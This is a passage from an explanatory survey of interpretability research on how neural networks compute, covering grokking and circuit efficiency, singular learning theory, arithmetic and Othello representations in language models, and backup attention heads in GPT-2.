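- If κ is 2 or more, any circuit that is less efficient than the best one disappears.

Most networks fall under the second case. The theorem assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data. Clocks at different frequencies don't meet this assumption because they score the wrong answers differently, and they complement each other rather than being interchangeable. So even if each frequency counted as a separate circuit, the theorem wouldn't predict that only the most efficient one survives.

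The definition of efficiency has to use the margin when comparing solutions with different numbers of frequencies. If it counted only the logit of the right answer, five frequencies would have no advantage over one, and would look worse in networks with three or more weight layers. Varma and colleagues list the focus on the correct logit as a flaw in one of their own measurements.

The theory depends on weight decay, but grokking also occurs more slowly without it. The researchers suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect and call their explanation incomplete. They also found that efficiency varied considerably between networks that had learned to add, perhaps because the networks used different frequencies. Some of these networks were less efficient than the most efficient memorising networks. Efficiency therefore depends on a network's particular weights and can differ between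 two networks that use the same algorithm.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures the simplicity of a solution by the volume of nearby weight settings that do almost as well. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A low λ means that this volume shrinks slowly, so the solution counts as simple.

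For example, suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only x², the value of y does not matter, and the settings form a strip with a width of 2√ε, so λ = ½. In a real network, the incoming weights of a unit with no outgoing weights are like y in the second case, because changing them does not affect the output.

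The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it with the data. After n training examples, a setting whose average loss is L has its probability multiplied by e^(−nL), before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Around a solution, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best still count, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

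F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, λ is its learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. F is the free energy, and the region with the lowest F has the highest probability. The formula approximates F for large n and leaves out smaller terms.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 10.

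| Training examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 23.0 = 33.0 | 5 + 46.1 = 51.1 |
| 647 | 64.7 + 32.4 = 97.1 | 32.4 + 64.7 = 97.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 + 34.5 = 134.5 | 50 + 69.1 = 119.1 |

With 100 examples, the simple solution is about 67 million times as probable as the complex one. The two are equally probable at about 647 examples, and with 1,000, the complex solution is about five million times as probable. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so the more accurate solution is always more probable given enough data. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable however much data there is.

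Using one frequency instead of five has opposing effects on λ. A network with one frequency may leave more of its units unused, and the weights of unused units can change freely, which lowers λ. But its small margin means that slight changes to the remaining weights can produce wrong answers, which raises λ. At p = 59, a clean single clock with a margin of 2.82 has a loss of about 0.11, and five clocks can bring the loss close to zero. With 3,000 training questions, nL differs by about 330 and log n is about 8, so by the formula the single clock would need a λ at least 41 lower to have the lower free energy.

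Researchers can estimate λ by adding noise to a trained network's weights and measuring how the loss responds. *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes a hackathon project that did this for one-layer networks and interpreted λ as a measure of information complexity, or roughly program length. The analogy is useful but inexact, because λ, unlike program length, depends on how an architecture turns weights into outputs. Ranking one-frequency and five-frequency solutions by volume would require estimating λ for networks of both kinds with the same architecture and training data.

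Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy.

### What spare capacity leaves open

A network with fewer units than there are useful frequencies may have to leave some frequencies out. A wider network can keep more frequencies, add more units to each, or leave its extra units unused. Among the solutions that fit, the one a network learns depends on weight decay, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and the amount of data, as well as on capacity.

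The experiments on unlearning addition show that the data can change the solution while the network's size stays fixed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows that the learning rule can too. The study trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to add modulo 31. In the standard version, the researchers used Adam with weight decay. They then changed only the gradients, rescaling them at every step so that each unit in the first hidden layer had a gradient of the same size but kept its direction.

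To count how many units a network really used, they calculated an effective number from the lengths of the units' outgoing weights:

(sum of the lengths)² / (sum of the squared lengths)

Two units with lengths 1 and 1 count as 4/2 = 2 units. With lengths 1 and 0.1, they count as 1.21/1.01, or about 1.2.

The standard networks used about 154 effective units out of 256, and 84 of the units had almost no outgoing weight. The networks with equalised signals used about 254. Despite this difference, the two kinds of network had almost the same weight norm (26.1 and 26.7) and average margin (5.0 and 5.2), so circuit efficiency gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

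The difference comes from the balance between the gradient and weight decay. Adam adjusts for the overall size of the signal it receives, so a unit with a weak gradient still gets updates of normal size. In this setup the signal includes weight decay, so when the gradient is weak, the updates mostly shrink the unit's weights. Reducing weight decay only for units with weak gradients, without changing the gradients, raised the effective share of units to 99%, as equalising the gradients did. Scaling both together left the share at 57%.

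The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network uses. When only the six strongest were kept, accuracy was 86% in the standard networks but 69% in the equalised ones, which spread the computation over more frequencies.

The equalised networks were slightly less accurate on unseen questions (97.6% compared with 99.8%), so the two solutions were not perfectly matched. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. The researchers took standard networks that had already learned addition and switched them to equalised signals. Within 300 passes through the data, the effective share of units rose from 60% to more than 95%, and accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching the other way reduced the share from 99% to 72% after 30,000 passes, and it was still falling.

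According to the study, all these networks use the same algorithm. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. For both learning rules, a sum of cosines fitted to a network's logits gave the correct answer to every unseen question, but it accounted for only 57% of the variation in the standard networks' logits and 42% in the equalised ones. Much of the unexplained variation differed between networks with different random starts, so it may be noise.

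The additional units made the equalised networks more robust. When the researchers removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose absence did the most damage, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the standard networks and after 61 in the equalised ones. However, the standard networks learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes compared with 1,540, largely by using units that had previously been unused.

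The effect also appears outside arithmetic. In a language model with 30 million weights, Adam with the same form of weight decay left 24% of the units in the ReLU-type layers nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3%, with a slightly lower loss on unseen text. AdamW, a common variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, left only 0.9% nearly unused. The number of parts that researchers find in a model may therefore depend on the optimiser as much as on the task.

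### Are larger networks biased towards simpler solutions?

The argument that larger networks find simpler solutions treats training as a search. A larger network can represent more solutions, so if training is biased towards simple ones, it is more likely to find a very simple one. This would explain why larger networks often generalise better even though they have more capacity to memorise. But the conclusion depends on how simplicity is measured, which the argument does not specify.

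*Grokking Can Be Steered* tests the number of units directly. It varies the width of the hidden layers and keeps the task and the training time fixed.

| Width | Effective units, standard training | Share of the layer | Effective units, equalised signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 31 |
| 64 | 59 | 92% | 63 |
| 128 | 101 | 79% | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 40% | 509 |
| 1,024 | 268 | 26% | 1,018 |
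| 2,048 | 332 | 16% | 2,046 |

With standard training, wider networks used a smaller share of their units but a larger number of them. The widest networks used 11 times as many units as the narrowest, so the share alone would misleadingly suggest that the solutions became simpler. If training preferred the fewest possible parts, the number should have levelled off once the network was wide enough. Its growth slowed but had not stopped at a width of 2,048 units. With equalised signals, the number grew almost in proportion to the width, so the strength of the trend depends on the learning rule.

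Counting the units a network needs, rather than the units it uses, gives different results. The researchers removed units as long as accuracy on unseen questions stayed at 95%. Standard networks of width 256 kept about 70 units, and those of width 2,048 kept between 33 and 98, so an eightfold increase in width produced no clear increase in the number of units needed. With equalised signals, the wide networks kept 138 to 229 units. With another change to training, which gave each unit an adjustable scaling factor subject to weight decay, they kept only 14 to 22.

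A trained wide network can contain a small network that does the task almost as well, without relying on that small network alone. Pruning finds this simple solution. In the standard networks of width 2,048, the effective number of units was at least three times the number that remained after pruning.

A wider network can even be simpler when simplicity is measured by program length. An exact description of a circle with 44 unevenly spaced phases must list 44 numbers, but a single integral describes the whole sum when there are infinitely many evenly spread phases. If wider layers spread their phases more evenly, they could have shorter descriptions despite using more parts. The earlier finding that units in wide layers trace cleaner waves is some evidence for this, although the half-integer frequencies in some very wide layers would lengthen the description.

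Widening a network adds no layers, so it does not change the number of sequential steps. The claim remains untested in these networks for weight size and volume. A test would have to compare the norm needed for a given margin, and the value of λ, across widths with the same learning rule and data.

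## Approximate rules in language models: arithmetic and Othello

Unlike the networks in the previous sections, which learned only to add numbers, a language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Ordinary addition also has no wraparound, so the model has to get the size of the sum right as well as its position on a circle. Researchers tracing how language models add have again found combinations of partial procedures, but many of these could not find the answer alone, however precise they were.

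### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. The researchers train a substitute, whose parts are easier to interpret, to imitate the model's MLP layers, which hold its units and alternate with the attention layers. They then swap in the substitute and graph how its parts influence one another on a given prompt.

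For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One path adds approximate values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and gets roughly 92. The other path uses only the last digits. One of its parts responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path alone determines the sum. Two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums, and knowing that the last digit is 5 still leaves 20 of them. The rough path rules out most of those 20 but cannot separate 95 from 94 or 96. In a simplified model of how the paths combine, the answer is the number with the right last digit that is closest to the rough estimate.

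| Rough estimate | Last digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 5 | 95 |
| 98 | 5 | 95 |
| 90 | 5 | tie between 85 and 95 |
| 88 | 5 | 85 |
| 92 | 4 | 94 |

The answer is correct whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so rounding the estimate to the nearest number with that last digit gives the right value. Two approximate procedures can therefore give exact answers on every input if the estimate is always close enough. An estimate that is too far off makes the answer wrong by a multiple of ten, while a wrong last digit usually causes a small error.

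A person who forgets to carry the 1 would also get 85. But the two-path method involves no carrying, because the rough estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. A model that adds this way doesn't need to store a carry, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B lost almost no accuracy when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the part of its activity that seemed to hold the carry.

The graph describes how a substitute for the model's layers processes a single prompt, so it needs support from experiments on real models. One such experiment had appeared the year before.

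### Removing the size or the last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. The model reads each of these numbers as a single symbol, or token.

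Zhou and colleagues took the scores (logits) that each layer contributes to the possible answers and split them into waves. Slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. Fast waves raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the wave's period. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with period 2 peaks at every even number, and one with period 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers call the waves Fourier features, after the mathematical method for splitting a signal this way.

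The slow waves do not have to peak exactly at 108, because the fast waves separate 108 from its neighbours. The model's predictions formed in the same order. Between layers 20 and 30, its top answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one.

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, the researchers removed one kind at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both.

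| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers supply most of the information about the answer's size, while the attention layers matter more for its last digit. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. These specific errors support the two-path account more strongly than the fall in accuracy alone.

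The fast waves come from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it had no clear fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, which has less than a tenth as many weights (124 million), reached 54% when trained the same way. But it reached 100% with each of five random starts when the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings from a model already trained on text. The large network's random starting point led it to a less precise solution even though it had enough capacity to add correctly, as the version trained on text did almost perfectly.

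Other models make similar errors. GPT-J is an open model with six billion weights, and 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The share was 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also found the fast waves inside GPT-J and Phi-2, but they could not look inside the other three models. The errors alone do not show which method those three used, because a model that added column by column and sometimes missed a carry would often be off by 10 too.

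### Numbers on a helix

A year later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a single description of how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the model's activity for a number a is a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

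Each value of T gives a circle on which the numbers repeat every T steps. A line and one circle together form a helix, like a spiral staircase. A line and four circles form a helix in nine dimensions.

Adding 36 and 59 means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is divisible by 5 |
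| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it ends in 95 |

With unlimited precision, the circle of period 100 would determine the last two digits by itself, and the line would only have to separate 95 from 195. In practice, neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart, so it works better as a rough guide to size. The circle of period 10 places neighbouring last digits 36° apart, but 95 and 85 fall on the same point, so even perfect precision would not separate them. In modular addition with a prime p, by contrast, every circle gives each possible answer its own place.

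If all four circles have equal weight and score answers as clocks do, the right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 10 scores 1 on each of the three smaller circles and 0.81 on the largest, for a total of 3.81. An answer that is off by 100 also scores 4, so the line has to rule it out. No wrong answer scores above 1.5 unless it is off by a multiple of 10. Errors of 10 should therefore be the most common.

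GPT-J's mistakes fit this calculation. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether failed carries caused these errors. Failed carries should make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but such answers were not especially common in those cases. They concluded that the model more likely goes wrong when it turns the helix of the sum into logits. They also found that the logits tended to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why the answers were more often too low than too high.

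To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem with a different first number, then replaced its activity at that number with the helix's prediction for the original one. They measured how much the logit of the original answer rose:

- Copying the model's full activity from the original problem raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer.
- The helix, with nine quantities, raised it by 7.21.
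- The nine directions along which the activity varied most raised it by 6.13.
- A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09.

The effect disappeared when the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, so the formula does not fit just any data. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all of the activity. The supposed carry in Llama-3.1-8B failed this kind of test, so the evidence for the helix is considerably stronger than the evidence for the carry.

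The helix may persist in these models because a line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of their variation along that line. But adding numbers by their positions on the line solved fewer than 20% of the problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80%.

In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the two helices to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. The researchers call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. Pizza networks can also get the angle of the sum without multiplying coordinates as a clock does, so "clock" describes the result of this step better than how the model computes it.

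### Units that act as narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion by looking at individual units. They studied Llama3-8B most closely and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations and numbers up to 300.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of this behaviour. The researchers plotted how strongly each of these units responded to every pair of numbers and which answers it promoted.

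Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Another promoted results divisible by 8, and a third promoted 0 when the two inputs were equal. Some units responded to only one input, for example when it was even, and passed this information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

The researchers call the collection a bag of heuristics, meaning a set of independent rules of thumb that work in no particular order. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of those with 5 as the tens digit. The first rule applies to 31 numbers. Only three of them, 158, 168 and 178, end in 8, and of those only 158 has 5 as its tens digit. The correct answer, 158, therefore gets the highest score even though no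 unit has carried out the subtraction.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. It required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a unit most and the problems the rule covers, so the rules describe the units loosely. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at plots, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model.

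They therefore tested whether the labels predict what happens when units are switched off. First, they switched off all the units of one rule and compared problems that the rule covers with problems that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others. Then, for one problem at a time, they switched off units from several of the rules that apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of important units whose rules don't apply. The labels are therefore informative about what the units do, even though many of them are inexact.

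In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more applicable units on average, but these units gave slightly less total support to the right answer. A shortage of rules therefore did not cause the errors. The small difference in support is only modest evidence that they came from weak support for the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether training later replaced the rules, using published copies of Pythia-6.9B from many points in its training. In every copy from step 23,000, when the model first became reasonably good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000, switching off 25 applicable units per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The model gradually settled on its final set of rules, and the researchers saw no sign of a switch to a different method like the one in grokking.

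### A shared sum or separate rules?

The helix and the bag of heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same units. A unit that responds only near the peak of a wave of period 10 looks like a rule for numbers ending in one particular digit. A wave of period 2 gives a rule for even or odd numbers, and the helix's line or largest circle gives a rule for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input of GPT-J's 4,587 most important units, about 1% of the total, as combinations of such waves and straight lines. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the units kept roughly 75% of their performance.

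The two accounts differ on whether the units share an intermediate result. In the clock account, the model first represents the sum, and later units use that representation to produce the answer. In a bag of independent rules, each unit can respond directly to the two inputs, and the sum need not appear anywhere until the units' contributions are added together in the logits.

In GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared result. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced much of the activity at the last position with a helix for the sum, most of that activity's effect on the answer remained. Units in layers 14 to 18 responded more to the separate inputs, while units in later layers responded mainly to the sum. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B. They suspect that this model also uses other methods, and write that the clock "could be one method of an ensemble".

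The two studies tested GPT-J under different conditions, so their accuracy figures do not help decide between the accounts. GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions in one study, which used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number. It solved 23% in the other, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions.

All these models read a whole number as one token. Models that read each digit separately must also combine the digits, so they may use other methods. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that small transformers trained to add long numbers digit by digit can exceed 99.999% accuracy, while only 7% of the 180 language models considered, with one billion to 405 billion weights, could add reliably. The transformer architecture therefore does not rule out a reliable method. However, the comparison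 covers only how reliably the models add, not how they do it, and the small networks were trained only on arithmetic.

The results also concern models from 2024 or earlier that had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can add column by column, so its layers only have to get each short step right.

### Different information or the same information again

Two rules in these models can support each other by excluding different wrong answers, as the rough sum and the last digit do. A rule may also repeat information the model already has. For example, once the model has determined that the last digit is 5, a rule that promotes odd numbers excludes nothing further.

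A rule can be useful even when it repeats information. The circle of period 10 already determines the last digit, so perfect circles of periods 2 and 5 add no information, but they can widen the margin between the right digit and the best wrong one. If the total amplitude is 3 and the circle of period 10 has all of it, the right digit scores 3 and its neighbours 2.43, a margin of 0.57. If the amplitude is split equally among the three circles, the right digit still scores 3 but the best wrong one scores only 0.5. The margin is then 2.5, more than four times as large, because each circle gives its highest scores to different wrong digits.

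The smaller circles can also replace the larger one. *A Geometric Calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes sums of this kind. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle of period 2 shows that the answer is even. The only last digit that fits both is 4, which the circle of period 10 gives directly. To test whether the model uses the circles, Goodfire amplified them to many times their natural strength. This can show that later layers respond to the circles, but it is weaker evidence of how much those layers rely on the circles at normal strength.

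An exact copy of a rule adds no information, but it can reduce noise if its random errors differ from those of the original.

Removing parts of a model can help distinguish these cases. If a rule supplies information that nothing else does, removing it should cause a specific kind of error, such as being off by 10. If other parts supply the same information, they can make up for the loss. The fast waves in GPT-2-XL show some of this overlap. Removing them from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and removing them from the attention layers lowered it by 21.4, but removing them from both lowered it by 72.7. The two kinds of layer probably provide some of the same information about the last digit. The evidence is not conclusive, because two different contributions to a margin can produce the same pattern if the margin is large enough to stay positive when either one is removed.

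The 29-point drop that Nikankin and colleagues found is similarly ambiguous. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that still promote the right answer, and partly to units that do not respond to every problem their rule should cover. A list of the wrong answers after each removal would help to distinguish these two explanations. If the model's answers were off by 10 or 100 without the range rules, but only slightly off without the remainder rules, the two kinds of rule would be supplying different information. If both removals led to the same mixture of errors, the rules would overlap more than their labels suggest.

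### Tracking an Othello board

Researchers have also found many partial rules in language models that play Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore needs to know the colour of every disc to know which moves are legal.

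Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C5". Its training data did not include the board or the rules. An exact method would keep a record of the board and update it after each move.

Several results suggest that the network represents the whole board. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to recover the state of each square. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did poorly when trained to label discs as black or white, but almost perfectly when trained to label them as the current player's or the opponent's.

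Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tested whether the network uses this information by changing its activity along the directions the probes had found, so that the activity represented a different board. The network then predicted legal moves for the edited board with close to perfect accuracy. Its later layers must therefore use the board state represented along these directions, at least when predicting legal moves.

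These experiments do not show how the network works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim research report, argues that it uses many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. The representation of a square often shifted towards one state and then back towards another across the layers. Separate rules adding evidence at different layers would produce this pattern, but so could a single method that gradually corrected its own estimate. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm, but they considered a collection of independent rules the best explanation.

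To see how local rules can determine the board, take a disc on D4. It can change colour only when a later disc lands in the same row, column or diagonal. A rule that checked only the row would often be right, but it would miss changes along the other lines. Separate rules for the column and the two diagonals could supply the missing information. (This is an invented example, not a rule found in the network.)

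The network's depth may explain why it doesn't update the board after every move. A game can have 60 moves, and each move's effect depends on the board before it. Eight layers cannot carry out 60 updates one after another, so the network has to process many moves at once. In a comment on the research report, one reader suggests that a bag of rules may be close to the best method for this architecture. If so, the rules do not show that training favors a combination of rules over an exact algorithm, because this network could not have run the step-by-step algorithm. A deeper network, or one that writes down the board after every move, would be a fairer test.

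*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) looked for more structure in the layers using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features that are each active only occasionally. Early layers mostly represented patterns on the board, and deeper ones tracked changes during play. The study also found features for a disc's stability, or how safe it is from changing colour.

The board representation and the local rules are compatible, because many rules can write to one shared board representation and later layers can read the legal moves from it. GPT-J's arithmetic seems to have a similar structure, with a shared representation of the sum and many narrow units that turn it into an answer. A network can therefore use one procedure at one stage of a computation and many at another.

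### Two sizes of one model family

Most of these studies compare models that differ in training data and design as well as size. Nikankin and colleagues' work on Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B is more useful here because both models belong to the same family. Like the smaller model, the larger one relied on a small share of its MLP units. Switching off the units whose rules applied to a problem again hurt performance more than switching off others.

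| Operation | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97% | 97% |
| Subtraction | 96% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 84% | 99% |
| Division | 92% | 73% |

The larger model was much better at multiplication but worse at division. Removing the rules also had a stronger effect on Llama3-70B than on Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have developed a more sophisticated bag of heuristics, but they say its more modern training could also be the cause. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama3-8B is similar in size to the two older models but its results were much closer to those of Llama3-70B.

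In this comparison, models of both sizes combine narrow rules, and the model nearly nine times as large did not replace them with one exact procedure. The comparison does not show that the larger model uses more rules. Counting important units would not show this either, because a larger model has more units available for each rule, and the wide modular-addition networks used more units than necessary.

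A better test would use models of several sizes trained on the same text in the same order. For each model, a researcher could group the units by the wrong answers they exclude, then find the smallest set of groups that keeps accuracy at a fixed level, such as 95%. If larger models needed more groups, they would be combining more distinct rules. If they needed the same number of groups but had more units in each, the extra size would mainly be adding copies. Even the smallest model would have to solve the test problems well, since otherwise a larger set of rules might only reflect the larger model's ability to solve harder problems.

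## Backup parts and similar layers in large models

If removing a part of a language model barely changes its answer, other parts may already have been doing the same job, or they may have started doing it only after the removal. Only parts that contribute at the same time form an ensemble, because errors can cancel only when the network adds the parts' outputs together.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

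Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John occurs twice, and others steer attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. These three heads work in parallel and the model adds their outputs, so they are natural candidates for an ensemble.

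Wang and colleagues removed all three heads by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The difference between the two logits fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though the removal should have ruined the answer. Other heads now copied the name instead. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, one had attended more to the first mention of John, and the last seemed to track the subject of each clause.

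Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Researchers can test this idea by checking whether a model trained without dropout also has backups.

### How large the compensation is

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ran such a test on a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The model was trained without dropout but still compensated for the loss. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups, although it may still encourage them in GPT-2.

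Researchers measure compensation by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the right answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the part is removed and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change in response. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. In the middle layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, compensation restored about 70% of the loss.

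Some of this compensation came from late MLP layers subtracting less, rather than from backups. These layers often subtract part of what earlier layers have added to the leading answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% compensation, although no other part has replaced the head. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers did much of the compensating after removals in earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers that subtracted less.

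Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of selected facts. They found that the rest of the model compensated in several model families and sizes, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the right answer's logit even rose after the removal.

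Part of the effect came from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides its activity by a factor proportional to the activity's size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

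Rushing and Nanda describe this rescaling's share in two ways. In one passage, it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. In another, it explains up to around 30% of the compensation. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model makes up for 0.6, rescaling contributes 0.3 by the first figure and at most 0.18 by the second. The researchers call their measurement a rough guide. Whatever its share, rescaling is not ensembling, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and adds no information about the answer.

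### Backups or an ensemble?

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names on other text, even when nothing has been removed. When they gave these heads the input that the regular name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. Both groups seem to respond to the same cue, but the regular name movers are mostly in earlier layers and usually remove it before the backups can respond.

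This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer starts from the model's current prediction and reduces the remaining error. If one layer fails to reduce an error, a later one corrects it. Rushing and Nanda found further evidence by adding a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, as they would if the error had already been reduced, but others contributed more. The hypothesis does not fit every part of a model. Heads that perform very common operations, such as copying information from the previous word, seemed to have no backups.

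In either case, a head that stays nearly inactive until another fails does not make the intact model more accurate by averaging. The three regular name movers could, if they do not all make errors on the same sentences. The four backups that already behaved like name movers may also contribute a little. The 5% figure therefore shows that GPT-2 has spare ways to copy a name, but not that it normally combines all of them.

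### Residual networks as collections of paths

Compensation is possible partly because of how layers are connected. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Transformers have this structure, as do many image classifiers. With an input y and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the result is

y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a residual network as a collection of paths. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so two blocks give four paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ.

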